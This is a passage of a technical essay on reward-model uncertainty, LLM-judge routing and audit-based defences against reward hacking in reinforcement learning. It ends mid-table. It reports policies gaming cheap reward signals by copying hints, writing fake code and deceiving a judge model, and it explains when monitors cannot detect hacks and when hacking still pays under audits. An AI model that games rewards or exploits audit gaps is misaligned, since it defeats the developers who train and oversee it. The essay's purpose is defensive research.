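Another solution, used by Eisenstein and colleagues, is to add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, compared the preference probabilities predicted by an ensemble's members, which also removes the constant.

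### Turning distance from the training data into a score

The pairwise model converts each comparison into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ. After training, one more pass over the training data builds a matrix Σ, which records how well the training comparisons covered each direction in that space. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

The term φᵀΣφ is small if many training comparisons had similar features to the new one, and large if few did. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10. The spectral-normalized Gaussian process, as this technique is called, needs only one model and one pass per comparison, whereas an ensemble needs several models.

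An idealized case shows the scale. Suppose n training comparisons had exactly the same features as the new one, the rest had nothing in common with it, and φ has length one. With the researchers' settings, the formula becomes

u = √(1 + 10/(0.001 + nw))

where w is the model's predicted probability for one response in those training comparisons, multiplied by its probability for the other. If the model predicts an even split, w is 0.25. Ten matching comparisons then give u = 2.24, 40 give 1.41 and 400 give 1.05. The thresholds in the experiments ranged from 1.20 to 1.45.

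### Missing data and genuine disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels can reduce it. A reward model trained mostly on everyday chat has this kind of uncertainty about a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the verdicts. If half of all readers prefer one joke and half prefer another, a thousand more labels will still leave the prediction near 50%.

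Calling the judge can help in the first case, because the judge may have learned what the reward model did not. In the second case the reward model's prediction is already right, and if the judge firmly preferred one joke, a matter of taste would become a strong training signal. Xu and colleagues therefore use u to decide when to call the judge, and ignore how close the two responses are. In their formula, contested training comparisons count as more informative and lower u faster, because w is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.09 for a 90% preference.

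### Averaging comparisons into an advantage

The policy's training algorithm needs an advantage for each response, and the pairwise model supplies only differences. Xu and colleagues used a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses in the group. For a group of K responses, that is the same as averaging the differences:

A(i) = [sum of d(i, j) over all other responses j] / (K − 1)

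Here d(i, j) is the estimated reward of response i minus that of response j. If the comparison goes to the judge, d is +2 when the judge prefers i, −2 when it prefers j and 0 for a tie. A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%.

Take three responses and a threshold of 1.35, with invented numbers:

| Comparison | Reward model's difference | Uncertainty | Difference used |
|---|---|---|---|
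| A minus B | +1.0 | 1.10 | +1.0 |
| A minus C | −0.6 | 1.50 | +2.0 (judge prefers A) |
| B minus C | −1.4 | 1.20 | −1.4 |

Without routing, the advantages are 0.2 for A, −1.2 for B and 1.0 for C, so training reinforces C most. With routing, one call to the judge changes A's advantage to (1.0 + 2.0)/2 = 1.5 and C's to (−2.0 + 1.4)/2 = −0.3, while B's stays at −1.2. Training now reinforces A and discourages C.

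The algorithm can mix verdicts from the reward model and the judge within a group, so the judge doesn't have to grade every response. But each verdict has less effect in a larger group, because the average has more terms. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from six pairs for four responses to 120 for 16.

### Accuracy at each call rate

Xu and colleagues compared routing by uncertainty with sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. These are the percentages of correct preferences on RM-Bench:

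| Share sent to the judge | All pairs, by uncertainty | All pairs, at random | Hard part, by uncertainty | Hard part, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Routing by uncertainty clearly beats random routing once a tenth of the pairs go to the judge. When 44.1% of pairs go to the judge, it closes 69% of the gap between the reward model and the judge, compared with 45% for random routing. A small number of calls does not fix most of the errors here, since sending a tenth of the pairs to the judge closes less than a fifth of the gap.

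On RewardBench, the reward model alone scored 87.3% and the judge scored 92.3%. Sending the judge only the 9.2% of pairs where the reward model was most uncertain raised accuracy to 89.2%. With random routing, 42.5% of pairs had to go to the judge to reach 89.1%. The judge took longer on average for the uncertain pairs, but the total time was still 245 seconds, compared with 541 seconds for random routing.

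### Results in training

The researchers then trained the same Llama model on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (here adjusted for answer length) measured the resulting policies' win rates:

| Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard, by uncertainty | Arena-Hard, at random | AlpacaEval, by uncertainty | AlpacaEval, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22.31 | 22.31 |
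| 0% | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 25.40 |
| About 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.28 | 25.70 |
| About 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.34 | 25.14 |
| About 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.45 | 25.98 |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in all six of these comparisons, but the differences are small, and the Arena-Hard scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. On MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark, random routing did slightly better at the lowest call rate and worse at the other two. The researchers did not train a policy with the judge scoring every comparison, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement routing captured.

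The calls to the judge caused little delay, since each batch sent between 92 and 276 of its 1,536 comparisons to a service that accepted 200 requests a minute. A human expert could not fill this role. The uncertainty-routed run with the fewest calls made 7,668, which would take an expert 7,668 hours at one hour per pair.

### Errors the reward model makes confidently

If the reward model makes a mistake and its uncertainty is below the threshold, the judge is not called to correct it. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy was 65.3% when 44.1% of all pairs were routed to the judge, compared with 78.9% when the judge decided every pair. So on at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the judge was not called and would have corrected the reward model's mistake. At a call rate of 10.7%, which is closer to those used in training, the minimum is 29.7%.

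These mistakes are concentrated on pairs where style is misleading. At the 44.1% call rate, routing closed 94% of the gap on easy pairs, 77% on normal pairs and only 60% on hard ones.

This can happen because the uncertainty formula measures how many similar comparisons the reward model trained on, not whether it learned the right lesson from them. If raters consistently overvalued long answers, the reward model would have plenty of data on long answers, and u would be low.

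Ensembles can also fail to detect reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies against ensembles, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, yet every member of the ensemble gave them high scores. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers, and every member scored those outputs highly too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and they call for methods that measure distance from that data directly. The score used by Xu and colleagues measures this distance and might flag a summary twice the usual length, but they did not test it on these hacks.

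*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that agreement among judges can be misleading. If five judges share an error with variance 1 and each also has an individual error with variance 0.1, their expected disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of their average error is 1.02. With no shared error and individual errors of variance 1, expected disagreement rises to 0.80 and the variance of the average error falls to 0.20. A router based on disagreement would call the expensive judge far more often in the second case, even though the average is much more reliable there.

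This evidence shows that confident errors exist and that policies exploit errors shared by a whole ensemble. The claim that *routing* steers a policy toward confident errors is an inference from how the reward works. The judge corrects some overrated responses, and training reinforces the rest because they keep their undeserved advantage. Xu and colleagues did not look for this effect, and their runs were too short to rule it out. With 256 prompts per batch, one pass through the data is 76 steps, whereas the policies that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b trained for hundreds of steps.

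If the policy drifts toward responses unlike the training data, u should rise and trigger more calls to the judge, which offers some protection. But Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of calls within the judge's limit. If the whole batch drifted, the threshold would rise too, and the reward model would handle comparisons that previously went to the judge.

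### Lowering the reward instead of calling the judge

A developer who cannot call the judge during training can instead lower the reward when the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a corrected reward of μ − σ²/(2λ), where μ is the mean predicted reward, σ² its variance and λ the weight of the KL penalty. The formula assumes that the uncertainty is normally distributed. If λ is 0.25, a response with a mean score of 6 and a variance of 1 gets 6 − 2 = 4. Coste and colleagues tested a penalty of the same form for disagreement within an ensemble, with a coefficient the developer chooses.

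Lowering a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain requires no verdicts from the judge, but it also penalizes good responses that are unfamiliar, which the judge could have approved. Like routing, it misses confident errors, because their variance is low and their reward barely drops.

### Buying labels to retrain the reward model

Xu and colleagues use each verdict once, to compute an advantage, and don't add it to the reward model's training data. In active reward learning, the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels, so one verdict can improve many later scores. Results from active reward learning have been mixed. According to Gleave and Irving, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement helped in about three quarters of tasks in the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots.

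Gleave and Irving found no such benefit for language models. They trained reward models on 4,096 human comparisons of summaries, each chosen as the most promising of 16 candidates. Three selection rules, including ensemble disagreement, did no better than random choice. In a separate test with known preference probabilities, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect the ensemble's members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

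One of the failed rules picked comparisons where the model's predicted preference was closest to even. Gleave and Irving think it mostly found pairs on which people disagree. This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' decision to ignore closeness. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does the opposite, selecting near-ties as the most informative pairs for training a reward model.

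More recent results also conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice and made each cycle of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. If a human expert supplied the labels, the extra computing time might matter less, but the rule would still offer little benefit over random choice.

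Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got much better results by retraining a reward model after each batch of labels. For each prompt, they chose two responses from a pool written by 30 models. Rules that picked pairs with a large predicted difference in quality did better than a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs, and they matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. The variety of the pool may explain why these results differ from those of Oh and colleagues, whose candidates all came from one policy.

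### Asking where a verdict would change the most

The value of an expensive check depends on more than how likely the cheap judge is to be wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) defines the expected gain from a check as the probability of an error multiplied by the loss when there is one. It tested this on choosing the best of four responses, with GPT-5 as the cheap judge and stored reference scores as the expensive check. Checking the 25% of prompts with the narrowest margin between the top two scores gave an average quality of 0.796, against 0.795 for a random 25% and 0.834 for the best possible choice. Errors were slightly less common when the margin was wide, but they often lost more quality. The judge's scores were also so coarse that the top two were usually tied.

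Asking GPT-5 for a range of plausible scores worked better. On a subset of 500 prompts, checking those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible gain over random choice. The test involved no training, so no policy could exploit the judge's confidence.

CARE, the method in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The cheap signal is a majority vote: the most common answer among the policy's responses to a mathematics problem counts as correct. The expensive check supplies the true answer. CARE seeks the problems with the largest corrective advantage gap, which is the distance between the advantages from the majority vote and those from the true answer. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Here are four cases, using advantages divided by the standard deviation as in the first GRPO table:

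| Four responses | True answer | Advantages from the vote | Advantages from the true answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 15, 9 | 12 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 | the same | 0 |
| 12, 12, 15, 9 | 20 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 |
| 12, 12, 15, 9 | 15 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 | −0.50, −0.50, +1.50, −0.50 | 3.08 |
| 12, 12, 12, 15 | 15 | +0.50, +0.50, +0.50, −1.50 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, +1.50 | 3.46 |

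The last row has the largest gap because the policy's votes nearly all agree on a wrong answer. A rule that selects split votes would miss this row, so the gap is better than uncertainty for finding confident errors.

CARE has to predict the gap because computing it requires the true answer. A small classifier estimates whether the majority is right from the spread of answers, response lengths and the policy's internal activations. If the majority seems reliable, CARE keeps the problem in training without buying a label and scales down its advantages by the estimated reliability. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts how many minority responses are correct, which determines the gap. CARE buys answers for those with the largest predicted gaps, discards the rest and retrains both classifiers on the purchased answers.

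With true answers for 20% of problems, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Labels used | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote only) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

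CARE beat even the rule that knew the true gaps, so better selection can't fully explain its advantage. The other methods kept training on every unlabeled problem, including those where the majority answer was wrong, and most of these methods eventually collapsed. They did better without the unlabeled problems. Discarding doubtful rewards seems to account for much of CARE's advantage, although replacing its second classifier with random choice also lowered the scores.

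Discarding doubtful comparisons requires no verdicts from the judge, so a developer who routes by uncertainty could also discard them when the judge is at capacity. The selection rule is harder to apply to work such as essays, because an expert would have to judge every response in a group, including the confident errors that make the gap large, to find the group's gap.

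## What the cheap signal cannot reveal about its own errors

Routing by uncertainty misses the errors a reward model makes confidently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can offer a general guarantee of finding those errors using only the data that training already produces, such as the responses, their scores and the policy's probabilities. Some information about correctness has to come from outside the cheap signal, and the expensive check is the most direct source.

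The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It assumes that this cheap signal accepts every correct response, so the signal's only mistakes are accepting hacks. If the signal accepts a particular hack once, it accepts that hack every time.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Let p be the acceptance rate, the probability that the cheap signal accepts a response. Let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q), and the probability of a hack is pq. Suppose these change as follows over a stretch of training:

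| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, p | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correctness, p(1 − q) | 0.40 | 0.378 |
| Hacks, pq | 0.10 | 0.162 |

The average reward equals p, so a developer watching it would see it rise by four points while correctness fell by about two. If the hacked share had risen only to 0.25, correctness would have improved slightly, to 0.405.

Correctness falls whenever

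p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the acceptance rate rises. In the example, the loss is roughly 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.050 and the gain is 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. Moya and colleagues analyze gradient flow, an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps. They prove that reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of such a run if and only if the inequality holds at some moment.

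### What makes the hacked share grow

Whether q rises depends on the sum of two forces, which the researchers call hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage.

Hack bias arises because the signal rewards hacks and correct responses equally. Each accepted response makes the policy more likely to produce similar ones, so the pull toward hacks grows with their share of accepted responses. This pull is never negative and tends to strengthen as q rises, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

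Leakage depends on how the three groups of responses resemble one another. Suppose rejected programs tend to be short, correct ones longer, and hacks longest. A training step that moves the policy toward longer programs will favor hacks even more than correct programs. If hacks are instead shorter than correct programs, the same step favors the correct ones, and leakage is negative.

In symbols, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the policy's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The hacked share grows when

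(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

where the first term is leakage and the second is hack bias.

The researchers checked this in a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which a policy picks one response to each prompt and every probability can be calculated exactly. Each of eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. Acceptance started at two thirds, and only the initial hacked share varied:

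| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls |

Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed the outcome. With an initial hacked share of 30%, correctness rose briefly and then fell with leakage of +1, but rose throughout with leakage of −3. A developer therefore can't tell from the hacked share alone whether hacking will grow.

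It matters here that the errors are repeatable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors, which strike different responses each time. In that setting, the outcome depends on J, the fraction of correct responses the signal accepts minus the fraction of incorrect ones it accepts. If J is positive, errors mostly slow learning, because correct responses still receive more reward on average. The signal in the first example starts with J = 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83, which would be excellent if its errors were random. But each hack receives exactly as much reward as a correct response, and correctness falls.

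In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that a signal's error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained model does. They trained models on arithmetic with a signal that also accepted wrong answers close to the true one. Accuracy rose and then leveled off too low. When the signal accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer errors at the start, yet the trained models did worse.

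### Two worlds with the same training record

The impossibility results concern the whole training record, which contains every prompt, response and cheap-signal verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The record contains no other information about correctness.

Suppose the signal accepts responses A and B to a prompt and rejects C. One of the accepted responses is correct and the other is a hack, which gives two possible cases. If the same training procedure runs in both cases, with the same starting policy and random numbers, the policy writes the same first response. The signal returns the same verdict, because its verdict doesn't depend on which accepted response is correct. The optimizer then makes the same update, so the next response is also the same. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two training records are identical however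 long training lasts.

Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this argument.

No monitor can reliably detect from the record whether hacks exist. If a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of runs when B is a hack, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of runs when A and B are both correct.

A monitor also cannot reliably identify which accepted responses are hacks, even if the developer knows that some are. In the two worlds where A and B swap roles, the monitor makes the same prediction about A, which is right in only one of them. Its probabilities of error in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

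The third result concerns what the researchers call selective control: reducing the probability of hacks without reducing the probability of correct responses. A method might achieve this without identifying every hack, so the result needs its own proof. Suppose a correction based on the record changes the policy like this:

| | Before | After | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
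| Probability of A | 30% | 35% | Correctness rises | Hacks rise |
| Probability of B | 20% | 15% | Hacks fall | Correctness falls |
| Probability of C | 50% | 50% | No change | No change |

The record is the same in both worlds, so the method makes the same correction in both. That correction does what the developer wants in one world and the opposite in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the record can guarantee selective control in every world that fits the record.

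KL penalties are subject to the same limit, because they use no information about correctness. The researchers showed this in the bandit with a different penalty, on the size of the reward gradient. In one world, training achieved selective control at every recorded moment without the penalty, but never at the penalty's strongest setting. In the other, training never achieved it without the penalty, and did so less than a quarter of the time at the strongest setting.

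*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains an earlier version of the argument. Its example is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the highest possible reading. The robot can't tell from its readings whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. For every true reward function, the paper constructs another that produces the same readings but reverses which states are good. It also proposes richer data as a solution, and counts semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the framing Amodei and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, among the safest options.

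### What outside knowledge can rule out

The theorems rule out only a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of correctness. A monitor may still work well on a particular task, and the argument fails if we know anything that excludes one of the two worlds.

Such knowledge can be a fact about what real solutions look like. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one study, models had to solve logic problems by inferring a rule from labeled examples. Trained models often just listed each example's label, and the check accepted the lists. One model did this on up to 74% of hard problems. The researchers in that study knew that a real rule should still work on a logically equivalent version of the problem. Adding this requirement kept the reward close to true performance throughout training, without any expert verdicts,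 but the requirement works only against that kind of shortcut.

Oversight checks run before training can also narrow down where the training signal is wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems from a policy before training. Solutions that passed the usual tests, about three per problem, but failed a larger set of about 105 suggested that the usual tests were weak. Problems with more of these false passes before training also tended to have more false passes rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This method works when the starting model already makes the mistakes that training will reward.

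A reward model's training labels also provide outside information, but the two-worlds argument applies again to any kind of response they don't cover. No uncertainty score can therefore guarantee that a developer will catch confident errors.

### Projected audit correction

An audit runs the expensive check on an accepted response to determine whether it is a hack. In raw audit correction, a developer audits enough responses to estimate which change in the policy's parameters would most quickly reduce the probability of hacks, then pushes the policy in that direction during training. This can also make correct responses less likely, because they share parameters with hacks.

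Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by a small unit raises both correct responses and hacks by 3. Raising the second raises hacks by 1 and lowers correct responses by 1. The rates below are in arbitrary units:

| Update | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step | +18 | +18 | +36 |
| Raw correction | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| Projected correction | −1 | +1 | 0 |
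| Training step plus 20 projected corrections | −2 | +38 | +36 |

The raw correction lowers both parameters, and most of its effect is to make the policy worse at getting any answer accepted. Projected audit correction first removes the part of the push that would change acceptance. If h is the gradient of the hack probability and g the gradient of acceptance, the remaining direction is

h − (g · h / |g|²) g

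and the policy moves against it. In the example, only the change to the second parameter remains. Because acceptance stays the same, every reduction in hacks must appear as an equal gain in correct responses.

In the last row, the ordinary step raises hacks by 18, so the correction must be more than 18 times its original strength before hacks fall.

The main theorem states when this works. Under gradient flow, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure toward hacks, the probability of hacks falls and correctness rises. A further result limits the hacked share over time:

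q(t) ≤ q(0) e^(−ct) + (D/4c)(1 − e^(−ct))

D is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacks, and c combines the chosen strength of the correction with how well it separates hacks from correct responses. If q starts at 0.5, D is 0.4 and c is 2, the upper limit on q is 0.11 at time 1 and eventually settles at 0.05. Doubling c halves this final limit.

These guarantees assume that the probabilities change smoothly, and the limit on the hacked share also requires the correction to stay strong enough throughout training. The most demanding assumption is that the audits cover every hack the policy has any chance of writing during the run, including hacks that become common only later. Taken literally, this would require auditing nearly everything, which a limited label budget rules out.

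Auditing only some of the hacks can still work if they are similar enough to the rest that training against them reduces both. In a version of the bandit with a small neural network as the policy, hacks remained common when a fixed set of audits covered few of them, and nearly disappeared when the audits covered more.

Random audits are another alternative to auditing every accepted response. If the developer audits each response with a known probability and divides the contribution of each caught hack by that probability, the estimate is correct on average. With an audit probability of 25%, each caught hack counts four times. The estimate is noisy, though, because in a batch with eight hacks there is a 10% chance that the audits catch none of them. With an audit probability of 5%, that chance is 66%, and each caught hack counts 20 times.

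### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave rules for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. For example, the rules 1 → 21 and 2 → 12 turn the input 122112 into 211212212112. The expensive check required all 12 digits to be correct, while the cheap signal covered only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one earlier mistake, so copying the hint was a hack that satisfied the cheap signal but failed the expensive check.

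The model learned this hack before reinforcement learning began. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct solutions, then on copied hints, and finally on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the signal would reject. Each reinforcement learning run had 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses to each, for a total of 320 rollouts. These are average results on separate test prompts from five runs:

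| Method | Share of accepted responses audited | Acceptance | Correctness | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Plain GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

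Plain training looks like a success if judged by reward alone, but it produced a model that almost always copies the hint. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses kept about 97% of the gain in correctness from full auditing and cut the average number of audits per run from 292.6 to 72.0. If each audit took half an hour, that would be 36 expert hours per run instead of 146.

The projection mattered less than one might expect from the theory. With full auditing, projected correction reached 85.0% correctness by round 5, compared with 65.6% for raw correction, but raw correction finished slightly ahead at every audit rate. Most of the benefit evidently came from the audits. The researchers also made the corrections strong, with each at least as large as the ordinary training step it accompanied.

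### How far a toy task with perfect audits can be trusted

The impossibility results are proved for models of any size and don't depend on this experiment. The guarantee remains impossible even if the signal is allowed to reject some correct responses. But the results don't establish how often hacking will grow in practice or how many audits will stop it.

Hacking does not always grow during training. In Zhang's experiment, policies with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps on tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of false passes stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. In the main family, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but performance on new problems was only 0.20 points lower than after training on the larger test set. The wrong programs that passed looked like honest attempts, and the models were already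 producing them before training. In the digit task, by contrast, the model had learned one easy hack in advance, and every prompt offered a chance to use it.

Auditing was also unusually effective because every caught hack was a copied hint, so training against one discouraged them all. A policy in a realistic coding environment might hack in dozens of unrelated ways, and 72 audits could miss most of them. The model also solved 30.5% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. If a policy almost never solves a task, suppressing its hacks leaves little correct behavior to reinforce.

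Egashira and colleagues found that much larger numbers of accurate verdicts can fail to stop models from exploiting the cheap signal when training uses them differently. Their cheap signal accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", models learned to write fake code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The collapse only slowed when the true check was used for every rollout on one step in ten, which took 12,800 verdicts over 500 steps. Using it on every second step, or 64,000 verdicts, prevented the collapse, but in most cases the models kept using the word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. These runs had no correction aimed at hacks, so they don't test Moya and colleagues' method.

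The most important simplification is that the audits were perfect, because a computer had the right answer to every digit problem. If a fallible auditor approves a hack, the correction treats that response as correct. Projected correction keeps acceptance steady, so probability removed from the caught hacks moves to other accepted responses, which may include hacks that also deceive the auditor. A policy like the one that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b could therefore do well under this method if gpt-oss-120b were the auditor.

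The evidence for remedies is thin more generally. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A follow-up by Li and colleagues used two coding tasks and models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and it also assumed that the expensive check was reliable. On one task, they audited a random third of accepted attempts and gave caught hacks a fixed penalty. Late in training, 46% to 56% of attempts were still hacks, compared with 53% without audits. On the other task, weighting caught hacks by the inverse of the audit probability suppressed hacking. However, the trained models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the same audit budget aimed at selected groups of attempts.

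## Choosing which attempts to audit and how to penalize a caught hack

Auditing a random third of accepted attempts failed to stop hacking in one of the coding tasks that Li and colleagues used. Simple arithmetic on the rewards shows why and suggests two remedies, which are to choose the attempts to audit more carefully and to change the reward for a caught hack.

### When hacking still pays

Let a be the reward for a response the cheap signal accepts, b the reward for one it rejects, and c the reward for a caught hack. If the developer audits each accepted response with probability p, a hack earns (1 − p)a + pc on average. That is worse than failing honestly only if

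p > (a − b)/(a − c)

The task gave a reward of a = 3.5 for an uncaught hack, b = 0.5 for a failure and c = −2.5 for a caught hack, so the threshold audit rate is 3/6, or one half. At an audit rate of one third, a hack still earns 1.5 on average, three times the reward for a failure.

On problems the policy can't solve, a hack's expected reward should be compared with the reward for failing. On easier problems, it should also be compared with the reward for a correct response, which is always 3.5. If half of the other responses in a group are correct, the other responses earn an average of 2, and an audit rate above one quarter is enough to bring a hack's expected reward below that average.

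On the hardest problems, where every other response fails, the required audit rate depends heavily on the penalty:

| Reward for a caught hack | Audit rate must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as a failure | 100% |
| 0 | 86% |
| −2.5 | 50% |
| −11.5 | 20% |
| −26.5 | 10% |
| −296.5 | 1% |

Setting c equal to b scores a caught hack as a failure, which is what the expensive check has shown it to be. Hacking is then still better than failing at any audit rate below one, and auditing every response only makes the two equal.

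Economists have studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats the size of the punishment as a separate decision from spending on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of catching an offender. For a developer, audits are expensive and setting a large penalty adds no expense, so the bottom row of the table looks attractive.

### Why a huge penalty cannot replace audits

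The bargain disappears if the training algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO does. A huge penalty makes the rewards in its group very spread out, and the division then cancels most of it. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains four hacks and twelve failures, and the audits catch one hack:

| Reward for the caught hack | Advantage of the caught hack | Of each uncaught hack | Of each failure | Total for all four hacks |
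|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hack caught | none | +1.68 | −0.56 | +6.71 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | +1.75 | −0.25 | +3.00 |
| −26.5 | −3.69 | +0.59 | +0.16 | −1.93 |
| −296.5 | −3.75 | +0.28 | +0.24 | −2.90 |

A penalty more than 100 times as large discourages the caught hack less than twice as strongly. Li and colleagues prove that no response in a group of K can have an advantage below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for 16 responses.

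This means that a larger penalty can't make up for rare audits. At an audit rate of 10%, independent audits catch at least one of the four hacks in only 34% of such groups. In the other 66%, the hacks keep their full total advantage of +6.71. Averaged over all audit outcomes, their total advantage stays at about +3.3 however large the penalty, so training keeps reinforcing the hacks.

A heavy penalty does help in one way, by shrinking the advantage of uncaught hacks in the same group. This may explain the results of two pairs of runs in which Li and colleagues set the penalty at −11.5 and the audit rate at 40%. Auditing single responses at random, which spreads penalties over many groups, led to 39 and 32 percentage points less hacking late in training than auditing whole groups at random. The two methods differed little when the penalty was 0.

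### A penalty that reverses the advantages

For the main experiments, the researchers used what they call a reflected penalty, c = 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. The penalty is as far below b as a is above it. With a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, c is −2.5.

Here is the same group after an audit of all four hacks:

| Reward for a caught hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
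|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

If a caught hack earns the same reward as a failure, every response in the group has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. The audit removes a push toward hacking but adds none against it, and hacks in unaudited groups still get their full advantage. The reflected penalty replaces the original push with an equal push against hacking.

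When all the passing responses in a group are hacks and the audits catch every one, any reward below 0.5 has nearly the same effect under normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Hacking also disappeared in one run with a penalty of only −0.25. The exact size of the penalty matters more in groups that also contain correct responses, and in versions of GRPO that skip this division.

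### Where an audit changes the most

The advantage of an uncaught hack depends on how many responses in its group pass. If k of K responses pass and the rest fail, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

For groups of 16 in which every pass is a hack, this gives:

| Passes | Advantage of each hack | Total for all hacks | Audits needed | Change in total per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
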